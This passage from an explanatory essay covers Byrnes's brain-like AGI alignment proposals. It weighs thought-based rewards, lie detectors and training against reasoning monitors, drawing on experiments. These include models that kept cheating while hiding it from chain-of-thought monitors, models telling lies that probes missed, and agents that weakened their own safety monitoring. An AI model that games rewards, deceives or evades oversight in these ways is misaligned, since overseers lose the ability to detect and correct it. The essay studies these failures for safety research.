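| GPT-4o: 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1: insecure code that users requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% |

Inoculation prompting left similar traces. One model learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an instruction that asked for them. After training on its own answers, it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time when the same instruction was present. The rate was 21.6% when the training answers came from another model. Dubiński and colleagues trained the models by example in all these tests, so the results may not hold for reinforcement learning. They still give developers a reason not to trust a clean result on standard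 tests. The remedies had removed the misconduct only where the developer was likely to look, so the models did not need to plan any concealment.

Agents have also interfered with monitoring outside such experiments. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened its safety monitoring during routine work and said it had no "satisfying explanation", according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

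### From language models to a brain-like system

Byrnes would not expect these experiments to settle the matter, whatever their results. He argues in an earlier essay, *Foom & Doom 2*, that language models act mostly by imitating people, whereas a brain-like AGI would act on plans that past and present rewards had made it want to carry out.

He uses the difference to explain why chatbots trained on behaviour-only rewards have mostly been pleasant. Imitating human text gives a model a lot of sincere niceness, a little niceness that would turn nasty given the chance, and a lot of incoherent behaviour. Training on people's ratings removes the incoherent behaviour but leaves the ratio between the two kinds of niceness unchanged, because they look the same. Reinforcement on tasks with checkable answers then favours whatever succeeds, which he expects to increase the nasty share. A brain-like AGI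 wouldn't start with any imitated niceness. These proportions are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

The spread of misconduct in language models may depend on imitation. If Jose and Stastny are right, a model that cheats becomes worse in other ways because human writing connects cheating with bad character. A brain-like system could learn from the same writing that people disapprove of cheats without taking on a cheat's character, so cheating might not lead to other misconduct in this way. Inoculation prompting, which tells the system that cheating is acceptable, would probably not protect it. The prompt may change what cheating implies about the system's character, but the reward would still teach the system to value having its work seen as done.

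The weak generalisation Yudelson and Ivanov found is also poor evidence of how a system that plans would behave. They think it arose partly because the models were limited and rarely explored an unfamiliar environment for long. A brain-like AGI could pursue a desire through steps that had never earned a reward, so even a modest liking for undetected shortcuts might generalise much more widely. This is still a prediction, because none of these models had a separate value function that a planner consulted before acting.

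Byrnes adds that developers protect chatbots from strange rewards by limiting how much each round of training on people's ratings can change them. Without that limit, a model may just repeat the word "bean", which is useless but harmless. The same limit on a brain-like AGI would prevent it from learning much, because all its abilities would have to come from this kind of learning.

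## Rewards that depend on the system's own thoughts

A thought-based reward depends on activity inside the system's learned model as well as on the system's results. A supervisor who can see only the results teaches the system to value whatever the supervisor notices. The human brain seems to compute thought-based rewards. *Reward Function Design* gives the example of someone realising that a confusing remark an important person made an hour ago was a compliment. They feel pleased at once, although nothing outside their head has changed.

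Reward code can't refer directly to a learned concept such as "that was a compliment". Byrnes thinks the brain solves this with small learners that connect learned concepts to innate circuits. He calls them short-term predictors in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. The equivalent in an artificial network is a detector.

### From labelled moments to a reward

An engineer could build a thought-based reward against deception like this:

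1. The system learns about the world until it has a concept of deceiving someone.
2. The engineer collects moments when the system was or wasn't deceiving someone and labels each one.
3. For each moment, the engineer records the activity inside the world-model, which is a long list of numbers.
4. The detector learns to predict the label from the list. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.
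5. From then on, the detector reads the activity at every moment, and the reward code uses its output.

Suppose a finished task earns 1 and the code subtracts twice the detector's probability of deception. Finishing the task gives 1 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.9 if that probability is 5%, and 1 − 2 × 0.9 = −0.8 if it is 90%. If the system only considers deceiving someone and the detector's probability is 90%, the reward is −1.8 before the system has done anything. This could help with plans for which an ordinary reward comes too late, such as sending a copy of the system out of the lab.

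Byrnes says the detector could be a probe or anything else that takes in the system's internal activity and outputs a number, even a team of researchers who pause the system after every step and study it for a week.

### The spider that is out of sight

Byrnes uses a spider to explain why the detector has to come before the reward. The genome can build a circuit that detects a big spider in a person's field of view. It can't build one that detects when the person knows a spider is nearby but out of sight, though that situation is also dangerous. The two situations are not identical, but many of the same concepts are active in both.

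Suppose first that there is no detector. A spider in view gives a reward of −1, and anything else gives 0. Two concepts matter. "Spider" has an activity of 1 whenever the person sees a spider or knows one is near, and "in view" has an activity of 1 only when they are looking at it. After many sightings, each has a weight of −0.5. Then the person closes their eyes. Only "spider" is active, and with a learning rate of 0.2:

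error = 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5

spider = −0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.4

Closing their eyes has made the person feel better, and the brain learns from the relief. As this happens many times, the weight on "spider" goes to 0 and the weight on "in view" goes to −1, because only these weights predict every reward correctly. The person now hates looking at spiders but doesn't mind knowing there is one in the bed.

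If the brain also has a detector that has learned from the sightings, the detector still gives, say, 0.6 when the person closes their eyes, because many of the same concepts stay active. The brain then issues a real reward of −0.6, and the weights settle at −0.6 for "spider" and −0.4 for "in view". Closing their eyes no longer produces an error that could gradually erase the aversion.

In both versions, the person's dislike spreads from the spider they see to the one they only know about. With the detector, it spreads into the reward itself, rather than into a prediction that later rewards correct. This works only if the detector doesn't learn while the person's eyes are closed. Otherwise, the same arithmetic would bring its output down to 0, so a designer also has to decide when the detector can learn.

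The same argument applies to kindness. Beren Millidge proposed in 2023 that empathy needs no special mechanism, because a brain that has learned to value its own welfare will naturally respond to other people's feelings as if they were its own. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that feeling something oneself and seeing someone else feel it aren't very similar, and that brains easily learn different feelings about things that have a lot in common, such as tofu and feta. If he is right, a designer can't rely on an AGI's concern for itself to become lasting concern for other people, and something has to keep rewarding concern for other people.

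### The case against training on thoughts

Most alignment researchers are wary of using a detector's output in training. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts makes them rarer but also harder to detect. He wrote that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability", where interpretability is the ability to work out what goes on inside a network.

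In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) turned this into a rule. Developers may train on what an AI produces, but never on what an analysis technique reveals about how it produced it. They need the technique to detect misbehavior, and training on its findings would make it unreliable for that purpose. He extends the rule to indirect uses, since fixing a flaw in a training environment because a monitor found it also puts slight pressure on the system to evade the monitor.

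### Where the training pressure goes

Byrnes accepts this argument for language models. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), he says that straightforward training of this kind is almost definitely a very bad idea for such models. He would make an exception only if researchers understood a model well enough to detect any bad thought, which he considers unlikely. But he argues that a brain-like design avoids the most obvious form of the problem because it keeps beliefs and desires separate.

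His diagrams have one box for beliefs (the world-model) and another for desires (the value function). Prediction errors update the world-model, and rewards update the value function. The detector takes the beliefs as input, and its output contributes to the reward.

The detector affects the reward, and the reward changes only the weights in the value function. The update rule uses each concept's activity but can't change it. A system that has received many penalties for deception would value deception less, but its concept of deception would stay as accurate as its predictions required.

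A language model has no such division, because the same weights hold what it knows and what it tends to do. How much this matters depends on how the detector enters the training:

| Arrangement | What the detector's output changes | Does it reshape the activity that the detector reads? |
|---|---|---|
| **The training algorithm works backwards through the detector** | The weights that produce the activity | Yes, directly |
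| **The detector reads the model in training, and its output enters the reward** | How likely the model is to repeat a response | Only as a side effect, because the same weights produce both |
| **The detector reads a frozen copy of the model, and its output enters the reward** | How likely the model is to repeat a response | No, because the copy never changes |
| **The detector reads a separate world-model, and the reward trains only the value function** | The scores that thoughts and plans receive | Not directly, because only prediction errors train the world-model |

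In the first arrangement, the algorithm calculates how each weight would have to change to lower the detector's output. In the second and third, it receives only a score for the response, so it can't calculate which way to change the activity. One commenter ranked the four arrangements in this order, from worst to best, and expected the last to be hard to achieve in a language model. Another suggested using gradient routing to apply the detector's rewards only to the parameters responsible for desires, but admitted that such parameters might not exist.

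### Where the pressure can still get through

Byrnes first wrote that the detector creates no pressure that directly undermines it, but he added a correction on 13 February. Suppose the world-model already contains two plans to deceive, one that sets off the detector and one that doesn't. There is no pressure on the world-model to form the second plan, but if the system happens to carry it out, the reward makes the system more likely to do it again.

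Suppose an honest plan earns 0.7 on average. The first deceptive plan earns 1 for the task but loses 2 to the detector, for a total of −1. The second earns 1 with no penalty. A system that never tries the second plan settles on the honest one. If it happens to try the second plan six times, with a starting value of 0 and a learning rate of 0.2, the plan's estimated value reaches 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 0.74, and the planner prefers it to the honest plan. Byrnes adds that a plan partway towards the second one might also earn something, which would let the system reach it gradually.

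The reward therefore directly changes which plans the system chooses, but not its concepts. It can still affect the concepts indirectly, because the system's desires influence what it pays attention to, and this affects what the world-model learns. Humans can already avoid sympathy by shifting their attention, as when they end the discomfort of a friend's suffering by looking away. In another example, which he suggests is controversial, Byrnes thinks many autistic people find innate social reactions such as the jolt of eye contact overwhelming, and learn in early childhood to avoid them by steering their attention. They still understand perfectly well that someone is angry with them, but knowing it doesn't set off the reaction.

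Byrnes gave this example in reply to a reader who thought the brain's method was robust because an accurate model of other people's feelings is useful for many other things. He answered that this usefulness protects the model but not the detector's connection to it. Another reader thought the brain might have such a system for moving objects around, but doubted that it has one for something as complicated as caring about other minds. Byrnes says the approach may not work at all, and claims only that it isn't obviously doomed.

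### Experiments on monitors that read reasoning

Nobody has built the brain-like version, so the evidence comes from language models. Many of these write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model can check this text for signs of cheating. Because the text is part of the first model's output, training changes what the second model reads.

In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks with a penalty whenever such a monitor detected an intention to cheat. According to Mowshowitz, a small amount of this training made the model more capable, and it cheated no more than a model trained without the penalty. With more training, it still cheated at a fairly high rate, but the monitor no longer caught it. OpenAI advised against applying strong pressure of this kind. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended that, all else being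 equal, developers should not train written reasoning to "look nice".

Other experiments had found no such damage. In *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought*, Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) set out to explain the difference. They split the total reward into one part for the written reasoning and one for the final answer, and asked whether reasoning that earns the first part can truthfully describe the work that earns the second. If it can't, the two parts conflict. They conflict, for example, when the model is penalized for mentioning cheating but can pass a test by cheating. A reward for reasoning in capital letters doesn't create a conflict, because a model can describe any work in capitals.

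Researchers trained models on two tasks, tracking coin flips and writing code with a hidden backdoor, then measured how well a monitor could follow the relevant reasoning. The monitor did much worse when the rewards conflicted but still did well when they didn't. Conflicting rewards were also much harder to train on, which may be why some earlier experiments found no such decline.

The distinction also applies to Byrnes's two deceptive plans, since a detector of deception conflicts with a task reward only where deception would earn more of that reward. If a designer made sure that an honest plan earned more than an undetected lie, the system would have no reason to look for such a lie. This is hard to guarantee when the work is open-ended and the checks are imperfect.

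Developers have also trained on reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists several Claude models, including Opus 4, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, whose reasoning was exposed to the training signal. OpenAI found a similar mistake in a grader that scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training episodes. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research points out that average scores could miss the damage. If the grader penalized a model only on the very rare occasions when it mentioned a misaligned goal, the model might learn to stop mentioning such goals while scoring as well as before on general readability. OpenAI staff thought this unlikely.

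### Experiments on detectors that read internal activity

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a lie detector to help label training data. They wrote about 65,000 examples in which a chatbot could answer a question truthfully or with a lie that contradicted information it had been given. With 5% of the examples, they trained a linear probe to spot lies from the activity of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. They labeled the rest as a person who likes a convincing lie might: 2 for a lie the detector missed, 1 for the truth and −1 for a lie it caught.

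If the detector catches a share *t* of lies at random, a lie earns on average

2(1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t*

which is more than the 1 for honesty only if *t* is below a third. But the model may come to tell mainly the lies that the detector misses, and each of those earns 2 however good the detector is at catching the others. Cundy and Gleave therefore trained models under different conditions and had GPT-4o judge how many of their answers were deceptive.

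When the model learned from its own attempts, the rate of deception could exceed 85%. The model instead became honest if the detector caught enough lies or a strong enough penalty kept it close to its original behaviour. When the model learned only from the fixed set of labelled answers, the rate of deception stayed below 25% with realistic detectors. A brain-like AGI would resemble the riskier case, because it would learn from its own attempts and couldn't learn much while staying close to its original behaviour.

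Follow-up experiments used models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. However, the detector could raise an impractical number of false alarms on material that differed from its training examples. The thoughts of a system that never stops learning would keep moving away from those examples.

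The most encouraging result comes from Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools. Its paper *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes training Google's Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false claims in long answers. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, searched the web and labelled Gemma's claims as supported or not, and probes learned to predict these labels from Gemma's internal activity. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, withdraw or correct it. Other probes scored the result, and Gemma's reward was that score multiplied by ratings for clarity and relevance. The reward probes always read the activity of a frozen copy of the original model.

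When the probes also chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction, false claims fell by 58%. Gemma making fewer errors accounted for 10 points of this, and the corrections themselves for 13. The other 35 came from inserting corrections while Gemma was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more careful. An untrained Gemma with the same probes and inserted corrections made roughly 31% fewer false claims. Before any corrections, the trained model made about 63 claims per answer, as many as the original, so it had not simply become more reluctant to make claims. The reward probes worked equally well on the trained model and on the frozen copy. Using them cost about $3,800 over the first 300 training steps, while having Gemini judge every attempt would have cost an estimated $344,000.

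Gemini also evaluated the results, using much the same procedure that had produced the training labels, although the researchers checked many of its judgments by hand. They acknowledge that with more training the probes might eventually stop working.

*The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* (July 2026) describes another experiment, in which ariaw and colleagues trained a model on programming puzzles and gave it access to the function that scored its answers. A penalty based on a probe eliminated cheating in every run, even though the probe was right only about 80% of the time. It did better than a monitor that had access to the ground truth but gave the wrong verdict 10% of the time. The researchers suspect that the probe picked up early signs of cheating. They also saw hints of evasion in a minority of runs.

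### How easily the system can hide the thought

These results fit the view that the harm depends on how strong the training pressure is and how easily a system can hide what the detector looks for without impairing its own reasoning. A model that has an internal signal of how sure it is of a fact can easily learn to express doubt, so honesty was the easy solution in the Gemma experiment. In Baker's coding tasks, cheating earned high reward, and the model could leave it out of its written reasoning with little effect on its performance.

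Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) that training tends to find whichever solution is easiest to learn. If the only way to do well is to break the detector, the detector has to be very robust. If there is also a legitimate way to do well, the detector only has to be harder to break than the legitimate way is to learn.

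This suggests that a brain-like AGI's reward signal should read concepts the system can't do without. An assistant that works with people needs to know when someone is upset, and it would lose a lot by keeping that thought out of its plans. The thought "I am being insincere" is less useful to it. A detector for a concept the system needs would still have the problem of the spider, because the system could avoid the thought just when it mattered.

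### Should anyone be doing this research?

Nanda thinks it can make sense to train on a model's internal activity, because some things a developer cares about are easier to find there than in the model's behaviour. One example is whether the model did the right thing for the right reason, or only because it knew someone was watching. He also thinks critics apply an uneven standard. All training relies on some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and he sees no basic reason to allow training on what a model does but forbid training on its internal activity. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, avoids the inconsistency by objecting to both. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (April 2026) reports his argument that training against visible misbehaviour already rewards bad behaviour that looks good. Its own conclusion is closer to Nanda's, on the grounds that current models became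 fairly well behaved through training on imperfect stand-ins.

Nanda takes seriously the worry that developers will lose their best test by training against it. But he doesn't yet trust any lie detector enough to count it as a test, and he notes that several kinds exist, so breaking one may leave the others working. He worries more about retraining a detector while the system trains than about freezing it, because he expects a new detector to still work on a system trained against a frozen one. He admits that this is unsettled.

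His critics worry less about the research than about how companies will use it. One commenter expected companies to adopt any technique that seemed to stop cheating unless someone had already proved that it hid the cheating, when the burden should be on proving that it doesn't. Nanda had argued that changing a leading laboratory's training software would be too much trouble without a large benefit, but another commenter replied that adding a probe would take a few days.

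Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes a more ambitious plan to break each training update into parts, label them in plain language and choose which to keep. If a model learned arithmetic from text written in pirate slang, the developer could keep the arithmetic and drop the slang. Simply deleting the slang from the update fails, because the model learns it another way. Goodfire says it has methods that avoid this by not "fighting backprop" (the algorithm that works out the updates), but it has tried them only on fairly simple behaviours. It suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another, to keep the check independent.

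*The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* argues that a developer may train on any measure of good behaviour, including internal activity, as long as other measures remain that don't fail along with it. It considers internal activity safer to train on than written reasoning, because a developer can hold back probes trained on other data or other parts of the network, or train new ones afterwards. By contrast, if a model moves its real reasoning out of the text, no monitor that reads the text can recover it.

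A designer of a brain-like AGI could hold back detectors in the same way. These detectors would need new labels as the world-model grew, and those labels would have to come from people who could still tell when the system was being deceptive.

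## Giving value directly to a concept the system has learned

A detector changes what a system wants through the reward, and the designer has to wait to see which concepts gain value. An engineer who can find a concept inside the world-model could skip the reward and set the concept's value directly in the value function. Byrnes described a plan of this kind in 2023, with "human flourishing" as the concept. He called the plan mediocre and had no strong reason to think it would either work or fail, but it was roughly what he would have tried if someone had published a dangerously capable brain-like algorithm the next day.

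He was aiming for a future much better than today's world, which is a far easier target than the best possible future. He was still more hopeful than Nate Soares, a prominent pessimist about AI, whom he understood to put the chance that developers would get nowhere near their intended goal at 90% or more.

### Becoming a moon enthusiast

Byrnes begins with a hypothetical person who is at an impressionable age, or on psychedelic drugs, and hears the person they most admire say that the moon is the best thing there is. The listener becomes a moon enthusiast. They gaze at the moon more often, perhaps collect moon trading cards or volunteer for astronaut training, and furiously oppose anyone who plans to blow it up. They like the cards and the training without having been taught to.

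One change in the brain could explain all of this. Byrnes argues in *Valence & Normativity* that the moon seems to have goodness attached to it because the brain has learned, as a rule of thumb, to raise the value of any thought in which the concept "moon" is active. In his simplified model, the value of a thought is the sum of the values of its parts, like the weighted sum in the learning loop. The thought of a moon poster on the wall gets some value from "moon", some from "poster" and some from "white circle on a black background".

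The villain's plan takes one more step, since it also contains the moon. Byrnes thinks the brain treats it as two thoughts in a row, one with the moon and one without, and that something like temporal-difference learning makes the loss feel bad. If the moon has a weight of 10 and there is no reward, then with γ at 0.9:

error = 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10

He is unsure of the details.

Byrnes agrees that a clever person would notice that it makes little sense to call the moon good. An action can be good because someone can do it, and a state of the world can be good because someone can bring it about. But Byrnes doubts that noticing this would stop the enthusiast from valuing the moon. If a stranger insists that people ought to put pebbles in their ears, and answers each "why?" with another reason, the reasons must end at something that simply seems good or bad, as the enthusiast's reasons end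 at the moon.

### The procedure

For an AGI, the plan has five steps:

1. Let the system learn about the world until it has a concept of human flourishing. It will need one to understand people who use the phrase.
2. Find the pattern of activity in the world-model that stands for the concept. Engineers could show the system videos in which characters say "human flourishing" and record what becomes active. Seth Herd, a colleague of Byrnes, suggests asking the system to think about human flourishing and freezing it while it does.
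3. Check that the pattern really stands for human flourishing, by studying when it is active and what it connects to.
4. Edit the value function to give that pattern a very high value and, to be safe, set everything else to zero.
5. If zero everywhere else turns out to cripple the system, let the old values fade gradually instead, while useful habits acquire new ones.

The edit has to come after the system understands the concept and before it can hide its thoughts, copy itself or otherwise resist. Byrnes hopes this period is long. He would keep the system in a closed environment and perhaps train it only on prediction at first, with no actions. Herd is more confident because large networks learn fairly predictably, so developers should be able to pause at around human level. He isn't confident about this once a system has begun directing its own learning or improving itself.

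### Why the plan depends on the check

Suppose engineers give "human flourishing" a value of 10 and everything else 0. A thought's score is then 10 times the activity of that one concept. The system compares two plans:

| Plan | Activity of the concept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Recharge the battery in order to help people afterwards | 0.3 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 |
| Play films of happy people all day | 0.5 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |

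The system plays the films. The engineers found the pattern while the system was watching videos, so the pattern may stand for "happy people on a screen", or even "someone saying 'human flourishing' in a video". A person with the same odd liking would also think the films were a waste of time, which would lower the score, but this system has no other values that could lower it.

If the engineers checked further and found a pattern that responds to people's actual lives, the films might activate it at only 0.1. The films would then score 1, and the system would recharge its battery. Byrnes thinks it is particularly important for the system to learn that the real world is real and videos are not. This might require training it in a robot body, which might put its developers behind their competitors.

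Even with the right pattern, the score measures how well a plan matches the concept, not how much good the plan would do. A plan that improves a million lives may not activate the concept "human flourishing" more strongly than one that improves ten.

Checking also takes a lot of work. In *New version of Intro to Brain Like AGI Safety*, Byrnes gives four reasons not to count on interpretability alone. First, some learned knowledge may be hard to describe, such as the thousands of habits that make a salesman charming. Second, if each entry in the world-model needs careful study, studying millions of them will take far too long. Third, the system keeps changing as it runs, so engineers would have to keep pausing it to look again, and fourth, a less careful company would not pause. He still wants interpretability as part of a plan, and the mediocre plan requires engineers to understand only the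 concepts they intend to edit, not the whole system.

He has also suggested training a low-compute detector for each of some 30,000 dictionary words. The detectors would not affect the system's choices, but they would show engineers roughly what a plan was about. For example, an engineer who saw the detector for "film" activate alongside the one for "flourishing" would have a reason to stop.

### Means that turn into ends

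A system that knew everything could manage with a single value, such as human flourishing. It would recharge its battery because it could work out how doing so would help people flourish. Real systems can't reason everything out each time, so Byrnes expects them to also need values on useful steps, which temporal-difference learning provides. With a discount factor of 0.9, if helping people scores 10 and always follows recharging, the value of recharging will approach 0.9 × 10 = 9. The value of an action one step earlier, such as writing "recharge" on a to-do list, will approach 8.1.

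Byrnes is somewhat reassured that value shrinks at each step back, since flourishing should then remain the system's strongest desire. But under the additive model, a plan that combines recharging and list-keeping and leaves people out scores 9 + 8.1 = 17.1, more than flourishing alone. Later learning should lower that score, because the expected benefit to people never arrives, but this helps only if the value function is still learning and the plan did nothing irreversible.

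The same learning would also erode the edit. If the code gives no reward for human flourishing, a system that keeps thinking about it first gets an error of 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. At a learning rate of 0.1, this lowers the weight from 10 to 9.9, and the weight keeps falling as the thought continues. The engineers therefore have to hold this weight fixed while the weights on habits change, or write reward code that supports it.

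Byrnes imagines someone asking what happens if the system reflects on the meaning of life and decides that it cares about its to-do list. He answers that this might or might not happen. He only needs the system's concern for flourishing to keep some influence, even if other concerns sometimes outweigh it.

### Finding "I am being helpful" from the inside

A designer might prefer to give value to "I am being helpful", so that the system cares about its own conduct, but this concept is much harder to find. If engineers show the system a video in which Alice deceives Bob and label the moment, they learn to locate deception between other people, not by the system itself. Byrnes would welcome an AGI that disliked being deceptive, but he would want one that disliked other people being deceptive to be switched off before it escaped, because it might try to rid the world of liars.

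Byrnes calls this the first-person problem. The direct solution is to record the system's activity while it is being helpful. But a system that is pretending to be helpful behaves the same way, so engineers can't tell which they recorded. Without much better interpretability, they would be back to rewarding whatever looks like helpfulness. Human instincts do seem to turn third-person facts into first-person wishes, as when someone sees all their friends in green lipstick and wants to wear it too. He hopes that once neuroscientists understand this mechanism, it will suggest a solution.

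If engineers did find several such concepts, they would have to decide how to combine them. Suppose a dishonest plan scores 30 for its results and −10 for honesty. Adding the scores gives 20, so the system lies. Byrnes would prefer strongly diminishing returns for each concept, or a minimum score that a plan must reach on each safety concept before its results count.

### Would the system fool itself?

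Byrnes expects that a system that wants people to flourish would not edit its own beliefs so that it thinks they already do, even though that would be easier than helping them. It would first have to form the plan to edit itself, and it would judge that plan by its present values. Similarly, a moon enthusiast who knows that the moon is a large rock in space has no reason to make themselves believe that it is a paper circle taped to the ceiling.

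A commenter pointed out that people often value a stand-in, like the paper moon, instead of the real thing. Some bodybuilders inject synthol, an oil that swells the arm without making it stronger, and some people who value peace in their group avoid every argument until the group becomes impossible to live in. The mechanism that protects good values protects mistaken ones equally well. Someone who values the paper circle will resist correction for the reason Byrnes gives, because by their present values the real moon is far away, hard to protect and not worth switching to.

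Byrnes replied by separating three failures. Engineers can put value on the wrong concept, a system can follow its short-term desires over its long-term ones, or it can want the right thing and be mistaken about how to get it. He accepts that all three could happen under his plan, but he thinks the synthol user may simply want enormous arms and not be mistaken about that. This makes little difference to the engineers. An AGI that wants videos of happy people isn't confused either, and explaining the engineers' intention to it would not help.

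### When the concept comes apart

Even if a system starts with the right concept, that concept may stop working as the system learns. "Human flourishing" is a loose bundle of associations that usually occur together in ordinary life, but new technology and new ideas can separate them. People who merge their minds with machines may flourish in some ways and hardly count as human in others, so a system that wants *human* flourishing might try to stop them. Byrnes imagines a system that freezes society forever because any change would weaken the match with the concept. He also imagines one that replaces people with an endless game of *The Sims*, in which the player looks after simulated families, because nothing it could do with real people would match as well. If the world-model changes while the value function stays fixed, the valued pattern might come to stand for something unrelated.

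Keeping the system away from new technology would delay these changes but not prevent them. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes warns that an agent can change its basic picture of the world just by thinking carefully about philosophy. He quotes the researcher Wei Dai, who argued in 2012 that losing one's faith in God is a mild change of this sort, because a world of people and matter isn't very different from the same world with gods added. A world made entirely of microscopic particles is very different from either, and it isn't obvious where to find someone's welfare in it.

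Byrnes is cautiously optimistic that engineers could at least detect the trouble. For example, values that normally agree might diverge, or the estimate of a plan's value might become very uncertain. The prediction error might also flip between positive and negative as the system considered different sides of one plan, or the world-model might settle on an interpretation to which it had assigned a very low probability.

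Knowing what to do next is harder. The simplest response is to give any such plan a negative value, so that a system in doubt does nothing. An AGI that sometimes froze could still do useful work, and it would be safe unless it was controlling something like a falling aeroplane, where doing nothing is dangerous. If it froze constantly, its programmers would reduce its caution until it acted, and nobody knows whether the remaining caution would keep people safe. The other response is to extend the concept sensibly to new cases, which the researcher Stuart Armstrong calls concept extrapolation. But no signal exists that could train the system to do this, because nobody knows, for example, what human flourishing would mean for superintelligent octopuses.

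### Two neighbouring proposals

In 2022, Alex Turner sketched a way to make an AI that wants diamonds. His agent would first learn about the world, then receive rewards for approaching diamonds while its concept of a diamond was active, so that ordinary credit assignment would attach value to that concept. An engineer would not have to find the concept inside the network, but the agent might learn to value the wrong thing, as in CoinRun, where the agent valued the end of the level instead of the coin. Turner argued that a system smart enough to understand its own values would protect its desire for diamonds, since losing that desire would lead to fewer diamonds. Herd finds this argument persuasive for one clear, dominant goal, but doesn't think it extends to several goals or to one spread across many concepts.

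John Wentworth's "retarget the search" proposal also dates from 2022. He suggests that training may produce a general-purpose planner inside a network, which takes a goal written in the network's own concepts and searches for ways to achieve it. If so, engineers could find where the goal is stored and replace it with a concept that people had chosen. They would have to find both the planner and the concept, whereas a brain-like design has a value function in a known place. Partly for this reason, Herd considers Wentworth's plan the harder one, and he doubts that training a network to predict text will produce such a planner.

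Herd thinks the strongest argument for Byrnes's plan is its low "alignment tax", the money, time or performance a developer gives up to make a system safer. Editing a value function that the design already includes requires little extra computing and no new approach to building AI. If the tax is low enough, most developers might adopt the plan voluntarily, without any agreement between companies or governments. Herd adds that a single edit would probably achieve only a loose initial alignment, and that nobody has shown that it would last in a system that learns continuously and can modify itself. He still put the chance of catastrophe at around 50%, and he hesitated to publish because people could use a plausible plan as an excuse to go ahead at full speed.

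His estimate of what this method requires may be too low, because it covers only the edit. A developer would also have to check the concept, check it again as the system learned, and perhaps accept a system that often refused to act.

### Finding and steering concepts in language models

Nobody can try the plan on a brain-like AGI, but researchers have tried to find and alter concepts in language models. They often compare a model's average activity on text with a concept and on text without it. Adding the difference to the model's activity while it writes is called steering.

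Steering can look a lot like the moon story, but it works differently from what Byrnes proposes. In 2024 Anthropic strengthened a pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models, which then mentioned the bridge in almost every answer and sometimes described itself as the bridge. Steering makes a concept more active, so the model keeps returning to it, while Byrnes would leave the concept alone and raise the value of thoughts that contain it.

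Finding a concept seems to be easier than controlling a model with it. In 2025 Wu and colleagues compared methods on hundreds of concepts in two small Gemma models. One method took the difference between a model's average activations on text with and without a concept. Given two passages, it identified the one containing the concept about 94% of the time. Steering with these differences scored only about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 2 that combined the presence of the concept, obedience to the instruction and fluent writing. Asking the model to include the concept scored about 0.9. Most of the concepts were topics or features of text, and the researchers had plenty of examples of each. It would be much harder to find "human flourishing" in situations nobody has seen yet.

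Chen and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to the first-person problem the same year. They instructed small models to show a trait such as sycophancy, instructed them not to, and took the difference in activity. Adding the resulting pattern to a model's activity made it flatter people more. Such patterns also helped detect unwanted changes, since the shift along a pattern correlated with the change in behaviour at between 0.76 and 0.97 across various sets of training data. But a model that follows an instruction to be sincere may be playing a part. The method finds the pattern for acting in a certain way on request, the same issue that gave rise to Byrnes's difficulty with helpfulness.

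A 2026 study by Anthropic researchers comes closest so far to editing the value of a concept. They found internal patterns for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and asked the model to choose between pairs of activities. Adding a pleasant emotion's pattern while the model read about an activity made it more likely to choose that activity, and adding an unpleasant one made it less likely. So in a language model too, something like a good or bad feeling can attach to an option and affect the choice. However, the researchers added the patterns only while the model was reading, which is different from making a lasting change to its preferences.

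Steering also has side effects and works unevenly. Da Silva and colleagues (2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models, and many models showed no improvement or got worse. Korznikov and colleagues found that even adding a random pattern could make a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests it had refused. Models can sometimes detect the interference. When Jack Lindsey of Anthropic planted concepts in Claude Opus 4.1 in 2025 and asked whether it detected an injected thought, it correctly named the concept about 20% of the time at the best setting. Such detection would be a problem for an engineer who planned to edit a system before it could object.

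These experiments mostly support steps 2 and 3 of the procedure, at least for familiar concepts. They provide little evidence about step 4 because language models have no separate value function to edit. They also don't test whether a desire installed this way would survive years of further learning.

### Why Byrnes lost confidence

Byrnes's main worry is still that the system goes on learning after the edit. In his December 2025 review, he called the approach "a hacky mess". He had written two essays on the problem that year and was no longer sure he stood by everything in the second. He was considering going back to the fundamentals of metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims are about, as one possible way forward.

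By July 2026 he had grown more pessimistic and had set direct installation aside. In his July notes he also gives a reason that would hold even if the concept stayed intact. He wants a system to have scrupulous honesty and sincere helpfulness as well, so that it doesn't pursue its target ruthlessly. These are first-person concepts, which engineers have the most trouble finding, and he now thinks the only way to get them is through pride in one's own character, which in people grows out of Approval Reward.

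## Rewards based on approval and pride

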